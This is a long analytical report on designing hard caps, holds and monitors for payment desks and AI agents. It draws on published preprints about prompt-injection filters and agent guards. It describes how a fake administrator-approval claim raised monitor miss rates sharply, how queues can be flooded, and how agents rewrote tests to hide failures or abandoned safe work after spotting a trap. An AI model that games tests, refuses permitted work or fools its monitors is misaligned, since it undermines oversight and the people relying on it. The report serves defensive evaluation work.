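Suppose the desk blocks any payment above 20,000. At the usual 10,000 payments a day, wrong payments could still total 10,000 × 20,000 = 200 million a day. A faulty program that sends 50,000 payments could pay out a billion without breaking the rule. A cap on the size of each action usefully limits the total harm only if the number of actions is also capped.

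A cap on the total sets a tighter limit on losses. Suppose the desk blocks any payment to a first-time payee that would take the day's total for such payments above 500,000. Then at most 500,000 a day can go to first-time payees, whatever the automated system proposes and however convincing the fraudster is. If nobody notices the fraud for three days, the most that can be lost through these payments is 1.5 million. The desk can calculate this limit without knowing how many frauds to expect or how good its other checks are.

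The bound covers only that class of payments, so the definition of the class matters. If an account stops being new after one payment, a fraudster can have the desk pay 1 to each of a hundred accounts, then 20,000 to each the next day. The total for first-time payees then includes only 100 of the 2,000,100 that the fraudster takes. Treating an account as new for its first 30 days would close most of this gap.

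A cap also has to count something that limits the harm. Money is convenient because the loss from a payment is usually no larger than the payment. An agent limited to ten emails a day can still attach the whole customer database to one of them. For emails, capping the number of customer records that leave the firm would be more useful than capping the number of messages.

#### When a cap really holds

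Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a preprint on monitoring AI agents, proves that a gate prevents every forbidden effect if four conditions hold:

- Every effect goes through the gate.
- The system makes its decisions and carries out their effects one at a time, so the gate always knows what has already happened.
- The gate rejects every action that would break the rule, and the system waits for its answer.
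- A rejection or a failure of the gate stops the action, and the component that carries out the block does so correctly.

The desk's daily total can never exceed its cap, however many payments the system proposes. The total starts at zero, which is within the cap, and a blocked payment leaves it unchanged. The gate releases a payment only if the new total would still be within the cap. If one payment channel bypasses the gate, the cap limits only the total paid through the other channels.

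The gate also needs enough information to apply the rule. Ferrando shows that if two histories give a monitor the same input but require different decisions, no monitor with that input can always decide correctly. For example, a gate that receives the amount of a payment but not the account can't determine whether the payee is new. It could count every payment towards the 500,000, which would keep the bound but stop many legitimate payments. The same problem arises if the desk removes account numbers from the gate's input for privacy, so the desk has to replace them with something that still marks new payees.

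The check should base its decision on what has happened rather than on what someone tried to do. Suppose an agent requests a change without approval and the check blocks it. If the rule is "there has never been an unapproved request", the attempt has broken the rule permanently, and the check will block every later request, including approved ones. Ferrando points out that this may be right for a task the operator wants to abandon, but it isn't evidence that the later requests are dangerous. Clearing the check's memory after each rejection is not a general solution, because it might also erase the record that someone had withdrawn an approval. It is better for the check to judge each request against completed actions and valid approvals, and for a separate log to keep the failed attempts.

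### What blocking can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any check that works by blocking, even one that never makes a mistake. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. All of them are safety properties, which means that any sequence of actions that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

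The spending cap from the section on conditions is a safety property, but that section's other example, "Every payment is eventually confirmed", is not. Ray's proof that no check can enforce the confirmation rule assumes that the check must never interfere with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. A payment followed by a confirmation obeys it, so the check must allow the payment, even though the confirmation may never come. Without this assumption, a check could enforce the rule by blocking every payment, though that would make the desk useless.

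A mechanism that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that can only block them. In Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit automata* (2005), the monitor can suppress an action and insert it again later. For the confirmation rule, it would delay each payment until the confirmation arrived, then release both. This is close to a hold, so a hold can enforce some rules that a block can't. But it works only if the confirmation can come before the money. A payer can confirm a payment in advance, but a supplier can't confirm receiving money that the desk hasn't sent. Ray notes that the mechanism loses this extra power once an irreversible action has gone ahead.

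Adding a deadline gives the rule a definite moment of violation but doesn't make it enforceable by blocking. If every payment must have a confirmation within a day, the violation happens when a day passes without one, and no check can stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result to handle such cases by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. So a rule is enforceable by blocking only if its violation occurs at a definite moment and the check can prevent the action that causes it.

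### How misses add up

These results assume that the check can tell whether an action breaks the rule. A check that relies on judgement will sometimes miss. Let *β* be its miss rate, the probability that it passes a harmful action. If there are *H* harmful attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

With a miss rate of 5 per cent and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

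| Miss rate | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

Whether a 5 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a single miss can do. The desk faces 20 frauds a day, so it will lose money on most days even with a check that catches 95 per cent of them. But it will miss only one a day on average, so it will lose an average of 5,000 a day instead of 100,000. If a single miss could wipe the firm's records, the 64 per cent chance of at least one miss a day would matter more than the average, and the check would be nowhere near good enough.

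The misses may well not be independent. One fraudster may send 20 nearly identical payments, and the check may treat them all alike. In the extreme case, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 get through and a 95 per cent chance that none do. The average loss is still 5,000 a day, but the desk now loses nothing on most days and 100,000 on about one day in 20. A fraudster who rewrites each payment after a block could get more through than independent attempts would, because each block gives some information about what to change.

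Adding the miss probabilities gives a bound that doesn't assume independence. If each of *H* attempts has a miss rate of at most *δ*/*H*, the chance of any miss is at most *δ*. To keep that chance to 5 per cent over 20 attempts, the desk needs a miss rate of at most 0.25 per cent per attempt. Ray uses this bound to set thresholds, but he had so few harmful examples that, with a 5 per cent target for single actions, all 23 judges blocked everything.

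The measured miss rate also has to apply to the attacks the check will face. If an attacker can disguise actions in a way that raises the miss rate by *η*, this can add up to *H* × *η* to the bound over *H* attempts. An increase of one percentage point can therefore add up to 20 points over 20 attempts. Ray found much larger increases when he gave the judges a short added claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Increases that large make the bound on harm over 20 attempts useless.

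A desk can limit its losses by combining the two kinds of check. The fallible check reduces the number of frauds that get through, and the daily cap limits the loss on a day when that check fails.

### Citigroup's trading error

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker in May 2022 shows that hard limits can stop a great deal without putting a useful bound on the harm. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in the UK's financial markets, describes the error in detail.

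On the morning of 2 May, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
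|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders before they left the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| No control suspended the remaining orders | 42 | $24.6bn |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled everything, about 14 minutes after the selling began. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and several national indices also dropped briefly.

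#### The hard limits

The order system had hard limits that blocked any single order above 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. These limits stopped more than half of the basket by value, so the relative bound held. But a limit of 2 billion dollars on each of 349 orders allows a basket of up to 698 billion dollars, which is more than the trader entered by mistake. Like the desk's cap of 20,000 per payment, the limit on each order didn't usefully limit the total.

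In London, the firm had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, which stood at 4 billion dollars in May 2022. The FCA found that such a limit would have stopped every order. A hard limit of 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading volume would also have stopped them all. The firm applied that limit to orders sent directly to exchanges, but not to orders sent through its trading algorithms, as these were.

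If the basket had been genuine, blocking 58 of the 349 orders would also have left the firm with a lopsided position. A limit on the whole basket avoids this problem by treating the basket as one action.

#### The soft warnings

The trader saw a window containing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the list.

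The soft warning for baskets worth more than 100 million dollars should have been decisive. But the market data needed to value the basket was unavailable, so the system displayed only a message, at the bottom of the list, that it couldn't find the total. The missing data also affected the figure the trader used to check the order. The system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, and the trader expected to see 58 million. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last window that showed the true value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars.

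A soft warning doesn't reduce the worst-case harm, because someone can override it. Warnings may still prevent many errors on ordinary days. Internal reviews at Citigroup in 2020 found that managers weren't monitoring how often traders in the European business overrode warnings, so the firm had little evidence of whether the warnings worked.

#### The speed of the sale

The loss would have been far greater if the shares had all gone on sale at once. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads orders over the day, and it sold about $100 million of shares a minute. At 09:07, the trader noticed a large and growing position in European shares. The trader then found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 09:10.

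A limit on speed gives an absolute bound, because the harm is at most the rate multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice and stop it. Citigroup had no firm limit on the rate or the time. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 main suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. One control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its limit from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. It suspended eight orders on the day, and the FCA concluded that a limit of 5 per cent would have suspended more.

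The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of 61.6 million pounds. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had introduced a hard limit of 4 billion dollars per basket, reduced the limit per order to 250 million and restored the 5 per cent price limit. The new basket limit would have stopped the order of 2 May, but it is about 69 times the 58 million dollars the trader meant to sell. If a trader adds an extra zero and enters 580 million, the basket limit won't stop the order, and the firm will have to rely on its other controls or on someone reading the warnings.

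## Measuring what false positives cost

People who receive many warnings tend to stop reading them, and most warnings are false alarms even when the check behind them is accurate. For example, suppose the payment desk's check holds 90 per cent of frauds and 1 per cent of legitimate payments. (All figures for the desk in this section are invented.) On an ordinary day, with 20 frauds among 10,000 payments, it would hold about 18 frauds and 100 legitimate payments.

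| Payments | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds held | 18 | 270 |
| Frauds passed | 2 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate payments held | 100 | 1,500 |
| Legitimate payments passed | 9,880 | 0 |

If clerks judge every held payment correctly, the check reduces fraud losses from 100,000 to 10,000 a day, and its false positives cost 1,500. But only 18 of the 118 payments the clerks receive are fraudulent, so the check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15 per cent.

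Precision depends on how common fraud is. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds that the check flags and *f* the share of legitimate payments that it flags, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same check can therefore look excellent in a test and poor in use.

| Frauds per 10,000 payments | Frauds flagged | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision |
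|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

Developers often test on data in which half the cases are attacks, as in the last row. A desk staffed for the 99 per cent precision measured in such a test will have far too few clerks.

The check is a good investment despite its low precision, since 118 holds cost less than 1,800 and prevent 90,000 in losses. The number of clerks may be a tighter limit than the money. The clerks can clear 400 holds a day, so if this check adds 118 to the usual 300, the backlog grows by 18 a day until someone hires another clerk or removes a check.

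### False positives add up

A desk with several checks holds a payment if any one of them objects. If *k* checks each flag a share *f* of legitimate payments, and do so independently, together they flag

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Checks, each flagging 1% | Share of legitimate payments flagged | Number a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 100 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 296 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 954 | 14,300 |
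| 30 | 26.0% | 2,598 | 39,000 |

Independence is only an assumption. Together, the ten checks could flag anywhere from 1 per cent of legitimate payments, if they always flagged the same ones, to 10 per cent, if no two checks ever flagged the same one. Checks that look at different things catch more frauds together, but their false positives probably also overlap less, as the rise in false holds in the invoice experiment suggests.

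A new check should therefore be judged by how many frauds it stops that the existing checks miss. The tenth check in the table adds about 91 false holds a day, which together cost 1,370. To pay for itself, it has to stop at least one additional fraud every four days. Its catch rate when tested alone is a poor measure of this, because it may mostly catch frauds that other checks already stop.

The chance of a wrong block also grows with each tool call an AI agent makes within a task. If a check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of acceptable calls, a task of four calls has about a 4 per cent chance of at least one wrong block, and a task of 30 calls has a 26 per cent chance.

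### What counts as a false positive

Blocking a legitimate payment harms the desk far more than holding it, so a single false-positive rate that covers both outcomes can hide most of the harm. In the preprint *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this matters by reviewing, one at a time, the recorded decisions of CASCADE, a filter they had developed. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in text for a language model to read. It allows each request, refers it to a person or denies it.

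The test data contained 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless requests. The developers ran the filter with and without an additional language model that reviews some of the referred requests.

| Measure | Without the review model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests referred or denied | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests denied | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Malicious requests referred or denied | 94.8% | 94.8% |
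| Malicious requests denied | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| All requests referred to a person | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Denials that were correct | 54.9% | 95.3% |

Without the review model, CASCADE's false-positive rate is 11.7 per cent if referrals to a person count and 1.5 per cent if only denials do. The 94.8 per cent detection rate counts referrals, so reporting it alongside the 1.5 per cent rate would mix two conventions. If only denials count, the filter detects almost nothing, because it refers nearly every attack to a person.

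The filter sent 68.5 per cent of requests to a person, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say would rule it out for most deployments, but about 70 per cent of the test requests were attacks. The filter referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless requests, or 10.2 per cent. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were malicious, as at the payment desk, it would refer about 10 per cent of traffic. Reviewers would still have a lot of work, and fewer than 1 in 50 of the requests referred to them would be malicious.

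The harmless test requests were also easier to classify than ordinary text. Nearly half were texts placed inside a fixed template that imitated a tool call. CASCADE flagged 3.2 per cent of these texts inside the template, but 21.2 per cent when the same texts stood alone. The overall rate of 11.7 per cent therefore depends on how many templated requests the developers included. For new text without the template, about 21 per cent is a better estimate, though it may still be too low because the developers built the filter using the same data.

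Reading individual false positives was as informative as counting them. CASCADE denied 23 harmless requests without the review model, all because of a component meant to check a system's output. The program ran it on the first 100 characters of each request instead, and it usually reacted to words such as "password" or "token". One person had asked how to reset a forgotten password. The developers also read eight random requests that the full filter flagged but a simpler set of rules did not. Four were everyday questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. Another, wrongly labeled "benign", asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the filter was right to flag it.

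### When a reviewer cannot lower a verdict

CASCADE's review model could recommend allowing a referred request, but the recommendation took effect only if a further condition was met, and it never was. The model examined 1,628 requests, moved 1,492 of them from referral to denial, and judged 90 not malicious. Those 90 stayed in the queue for human review; 57 were harmless and 33 were malicious.

Whether it was right to ignore those 90 verdicts depends on the costs and on how common attacks are. With the desk's costs, allowing all 90 would have saved 57 × 15 = 855 and lost 33 × 5,000 = 165,000. But the test data contained far more attacks than the desk would handle. As an illustration, the table applies the same rates to the desk's 9,980 legitimate payments and 20 frauds.

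| Verdict of the review model | Test data: harmless | Test data: malicious | Desk: legitimate | Desk: fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny instead of refer | 49 | 1,443 | 322 | 8 |
| Not malicious (ignored) | 57 | 33 | 374 | 0.2 |

At the desk, acting on the "not malicious" verdicts would avoid 374 needless holds, saving about 5,600 a day, and let through one more fraud every five days, at an average cost of 950 a day. Letting the model lower a verdict would now save more than it loses. But this assumes that fraudsters don't respond. Once a favourable verdict can release money, fraudsters have a reason to write purpose lines that obtain one. If that worked for more than about 6 per cent of frauds, the savings would be gone. A downgrade-only design gives up the savings to avoid that risk.

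In the test data, 97 per cent of the requests the model moved to denial were malicious, but at the desk it would block 322 legitimate payments to stop 8 frauds that were already on hold. Blocking those payments instead of holding them would add almost 60,000 a day to the desk's costs, so it would be better to leave them with the clerks.

### When people stop believing the check

The figures so far are based on clerks judging every held payment correctly, which is optimistic when five out of six holds are false alarms. If the clerks grow used to releasing payments and wrongly release one held fraud in ten, the desk loses another 1.8 × 5,000 = 9,000 a day, which is six times what the false holds cost in clerks' time and delay.

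Hospitals have long had this problem. Prescribing software warns clinicians about drugs that interact badly, but clinicians ignore many of the warnings, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US health agency. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) say earlier alerts had modest results because clinicians' response to them was low.

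One remedy is to make warnings harder to ignore. In another trial, mentioned earlier, Strom's team tested a nearly hard stop, an alert that clinicians can override only with extra effort, usually by calling the pharmacy. It concerned a potentially dangerous interaction between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007.

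Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions for either drug triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 per cent of alerts in the group with the nearly hard stop and 13.5 per cent in the other group. The nearly hard stop clearly changed what clinicians prescribed, though they still reordered the drug after more than two in five of its alerts.

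The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly hard-stop group had received treatment late. The two groups together had only 342 alerts, so more than 1 per cent of the nearly hard stops led to a delay. The trial's main measure could not detect these delays because it counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

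Strom concluded that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good*. He gave the example of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. Researchers have proved very few of the millions of possible drug interactions to be clinically important, according to the same article. If a hospital warned about all of them, its clinicians would learn to ignore the few that matter. Making every warning a hard stop would prevent clinicians from ignoring them, but it would delay many treatments.

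### What agents lose

When a check blocks an AI agent's action, the agent may finish the task another way, complete only part of it or abandon it. The false-positive rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so evaluations also need to count completed work. Ray's strict gate, which blocked 78 per cent of tool calls, showed how much work a check can prevent.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) trains a small language model to examine each tool call before it runs. When the model classifies a call as unsafe, the program blocks the call and prompts the agent to revise its action. The table compares the same agent with and without this check on three benchmarks. Harm means successful attacks in the first two benchmarks and a score for malicious behaviour in the third, AgentHarm, which mixes openly harmful requests with harmless ones.

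| Benchmark | Harm without guard | Harm with guard | Harmless tasks done without guard | Harmless tasks done with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

The preprint's summary reports that StepGuard reduced completed work by 2.8 percentage points. This is the average for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and it excludes AgentHarm, where the loss was 18.1 points. To estimate the loss in practice, readers could use the benchmark that most resembles their own agent's work.

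Zheng and colleagues also read all 307 of StepGuard's false positives on fixed test examples and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the false positive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious material that the agent had handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a danger | 64 | 20.8% |
| External action that someone had authorised | 10 | 3.3% |
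| Broad action within the agent's authority | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The largest group of false positives is a serious problem for a payment agent, since every payment uses a sensitive tool. Telling the guard what the user has authorised might help, and Zheng and colleagues suggest training it on more examples with explicit authorisation. In the next group, the danger was real but the agent had already dealt with it, for instance by ignoring a planted instruction. A check that judges the proposed action, and treats suspicious text nearby only as context, would avoid many of these. Clumsy work may deserve attention too, but a safety check is the wrong place to address it.

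Some false positives could be removed with little loss of security. An earlier version of StepGuard wrongly flagged 24.7 per cent of safe examples. The researchers then changed the training to give more weight to whichever kind of example, safe or unsafe, the model was judging worse, and the final version wrongly flagged 21.6 per cent. With the final version, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed rose from 85.3 to 90.7 per cent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 66.7 per cent on AgentDyn, while the rate of successful attacks rose by only 0.3 percentage points on each.

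The false-positive rate on fixed examples was a poor guide to how much work the agent completed. A guard with a rate above 20 per cent did not measurably reduce completed work on AgentDojo. This is probably partly because the fixed examples are harder than routine calls, and partly because the agent can revise a blocked action and carry on.

#### Work abandoned after a warning

Agents can also leave work undone by becoming too cautious. Dai and Wang (2026), in the preprint *AGENTGUARD*, derived 15 written rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents and gave the relevant ones to an agent as it worked. AgentGuard only adds instructions to the agent's prompt and cannot stop an action, so it is not a downgrade-only check, but Dai and Wang counted its gains and losses unusually carefully. They ran each of 100 programming tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task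 contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among several legitimate steps.

Three reviewers judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, with some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, and no safer | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
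| Less safe, with legitimate work lost | 1 |

Dai and Wang summarise this as 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. The 32 excludes the 29 runs that became safer but also lost legitimate work. With those included, 55 runs, or 18 per cent, lost some legitimate work to the rules.

Overall, the rules still helped. The share of runs in which the agent did something wrong, such as rewriting a test to hide a failure, fell from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent. The share that avoided every error and completed all the legitimate work rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent. The share that completed the legitimate work, with or without errors, fell from 49.0 to 42.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. Because every task contained a trap, the experiment does not measure how much legitimate work the rules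 would prevent on ordinary tasks.

The main problem was that the agent often stopped altogether after recognising a trap. In 58 runs, it refused or abandoned work that was still safe and possible. A check that blocks one step should therefore tell the agent which step it blocked and that the rest of the task can continue, unless the remaining steps depend on the blocked one.

#### Robots that refuse to move

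The preprint *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards for household robots in a simulator, using 300 safe instructions. Without a guard, the robot completed 64.8 per cent of the tasks. AgentSpec, a guard that applies fixed rules to each movement, stopped 3.4 per cent of the safe instructions, and completion fell only slightly, to 63.8 per cent. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to reason about each movement, stopped 91.0 per cent; completion fell to 11.3 per cent, and tasks took more than four times as long.

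Even these figures don't directly measure how many tasks were lost. RoboSafe let only 9 per cent of the safe instructions proceed without interference, but the robot completed 11.3 per cent of them. It must therefore have completed some tasks after an interruption, presumably because RoboSafe can propose a corrected action. Conversely, stopping a task that the robot would have failed anyway doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The useful comparison is between completion rates with and without the guard on the same tasks.

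### Error rates that developers publish

Most published error rates come from the people who built the check. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other defences for agents that use the same tool standard as their own defence, and found that only three reported a usable false-positive rate, measured under different conditions. One of them, MCPShield, refused between 2.35 and 29.41 per cent of harmless servers, depending on which language model it used. In another, by Jamshidi and colleagues, turning on every safeguard raised false positives to 21.6 per cent and reduced task success from 93.5 to 78.4 per cent.

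A developer can also choose the setting that gives the best headline result. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports two settings of a system that examines an agent's actions before they run.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The stricter setting stopped three more attacks but blocked 36 per cent of legitimate actions. One classifier caused 14 of the 18 false positives. It was trained on prompt-injection text, and it labelled ordinary emails and file changes as attacks with high confidence. By default, the system skips this classifier for seven types of action and has a language model judge them instead. This is better than exempting those actions because the language model still checks each one.

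The default setting produced no false positives, but the test included only 50 legitimate actions, so the true rate could be as high as 7.1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At the payment desk, that would mean about 700 false holds a day. Fokou also refined the system's rules after earlier tests had exposed gaps, so new actions may give worse results.

The desk would need about 380 legitimate payments in a row without a false positive to show, again at the 95 per cent level, that a check wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate payments. It handles that many in under an hour, so it has little reason to rely on a developer's small sample. It can run the check on live payments for a week without acting on the results, then have clerks look into the payments the check would have held.

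### Costs that don't appear in the rate

Every check takes time, even when it passes the action. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call, or about 2.5 seconds for a typical AgentDojo task, which was 7 per cent of the total time. CASCADE's review model took 2.5 seconds for each request it examined, and using it reduced the filter's throughput from 84 requests a second to 1.2. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an invoice due next week, but it might for a shopper at a till or a robot in motion.

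Delay also leads people and agents to try again. A supplier whose payment is on hold may send the invoice a second time, and if two clerks each release one copy, the desk pays twice. An agent may retry a blocked call with slightly different wording, which takes more time and creates another chance for the check to be wrong. The desk can reduce both problems by telling people that a payment is on hold and when to expect a decision, and by linking resubmitted invoices to the original.

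The most expensive response is to switch the check off. Suppose a quarter of the firm's departments complain about late payments and get an exemption. If frauds are spread evenly across departments, the check stops 13.5 frauds a day instead of 18, and losses rise by 22,500, which is 15 times what all the false holds cost. An exemption is also hard to notice later, because of the payments the check sees, it still flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones and catches 90 per cent of the frauds. The desk should count exempt payments in the total and put an end date on every exemption.

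Outsiders can cause false positives on purpose by adding words that trigger a check, as in the example of the held ambulance. They could exploit a weakness like CASCADE's mistaken reaction to the word "password". An outsider can also send many harmless items that a check is sure to hold. Two hundred such invoices would cost the desk 3,000 and take up half of what its clerks can clear in a day, while a real fraud waited in the same queue or got past a hurried clerk. It helps to limit how many holds one sender can add to the main queue and to review the payments with the largest possible loss first. Holds beyond that limit should go to a separate queue, since releasing them automatically would reward the attack.

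### What to report

Anyone judging a check needs enough figures to calculate its cost from their own prices and fraud rate. A short report on the desk's check might look like this. The last row assumes that clerks release 80 of the 100 false holds before their deadlines.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Legitimate payments held or blocked | 1.0% |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 0% |
| All payments held | 1.2% |
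| Flags that were frauds (precision) | 15% |
| Frauds passed | 10% |
| Legitimate payments completed on time | 99.8% |

The first two rows give the false-positive rate under both conventions. The share of payments held determines how many clerks the desk needs, and precision is how often those clerks will find fraud in a held payment. Both figures depend on how common fraud is, so the report should also state what share of all payments are fraudulent. A reader at a desk where fraud is ten times as common can then recalculate both figures.

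Measuring completed work requires a baseline from before the desk installed the check, because some payments are late for other reasons. If 99.9 per cent of legitimate payments were on time then, the check made about 10 more payments late each day. An average may not show who bears the delay. Those 10 payments might all go to new suppliers, who are the most likely to trigger a hold and the least able to wait for their money.

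## Choosing between passing, holding and blocking

Even with a good estimate of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, a check needs a rule for choosing an outcome. The usual rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability of fraud given all the information the check has about the payment, and suppose that clerks release 5 per cent of the frauds they review. (All figures for the desk in this section are invented.) A fraud still costs 5,000, a hold 15 and a blocked legitimate payment 200, so the expected costs are as follows.

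- Passing costs 5,000*p*.
- Holding costs 15 + 250*p*, because a held fraud still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through.
- Blocking costs 200(1 − *p*).

Holding is cheaper than passing when *p* is above 15/4,750, or about 0.3 per cent. Blocking is cheaper than holding when *p* is above 185/450, or about 41 per cent.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of passing | Cost of holding | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
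|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 15 | 200 | pass |
| 2% | 100 | 20 | 196 | hold |
| 20% | 1,000 | 65 | 160 | hold |
| 60% | 3,000 | 165 | 80 | block |

Let *L* be the loss from a fraud, *h* the cost of a hold, *b* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment and *m* the share of held frauds that clerks miss. The desk should hold a payment when its probability of fraud is above *h*/((1 − *m*)*L*) and block it when that probability is above (*b* − *h*)/(*b* + *mL*), as long as the first threshold is lower.

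Both thresholds fall as the possible loss grows. If a fraud costs the full amount of the payment, the desk should hold a payment of 100,000 when the chance of fraud is above 0.016 per cent and block it when the chance is above 3.6 per cent. If the desk's only evidence is its overall fraud rate of 0.2 per cent, any payment above about 7,900 is worth holding. The desk's limit of 5,000 is a rough and slightly stricter version of this rule.

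The result is still only one verdict among several, so it can't release a payment that another check has held.

### When review is slow or the queue is full

The thresholds depend on how quickly and how well clerks work.

| Situation | Cost of a hold | Held frauds missed | Hold above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 15 | 5% | 0.3% | 41% |
| Hurried clerks | 15 | 30% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Slow review | 100 | 5% | 2.1% | 22% |
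| Very slow review | 190 | 5% | never | 3.8% |

When review is slow, the range in which holding makes sense shrinks at both ends. Once a hold costs more than about 183, holding is never the cheapest choice. Careless review mainly lowers the threshold for blocking.

When the queue is full, each new hold takes a clerk away from another payment. Suppose three payments arrive with a 0.5, 4 and 35 per cent chance of fraud, and a clerk has time to review only one. A hold saves about 9 on the first payment, 167 on the second and 28 on the third, compared with the cheaper of passing and blocking. The clerk should therefore review the payment at 4 per cent, while the desk passes the one at 0.5 per cent and blocks the one at 35 per cent.

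Online platforms face the same problem when they decide which posts to remove and which to send to moderators. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) criticises fixed thresholds because they ignore changes in review capacity and the uncertainty of the estimates. Its model therefore includes the congestion that delays reviews. Reviewers also see only the posts that the filter sends them, so the data for improving the filter is a biased sample.

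If the threshold for holding payments rises when the queue is full, a fraudster can gain by flooding the queue first. For example, if a hold effectively costs 100, a payment with a 2 per cent chance of fraud passes without being held. A person should decide in advance how far the threshold may rise.

### Chow's reject option

The desk's rule is a variant of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. Chow let the system decline to classify a case. He called this rejecting the case, but in this report's terms it is a hold, not a block. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *c*, with *c* below one half, the system should decline whenever *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The desk's thresholds are lopsided because a missed fraud causes a far larger loss than a wrong block, and because its clerks make mistakes too.

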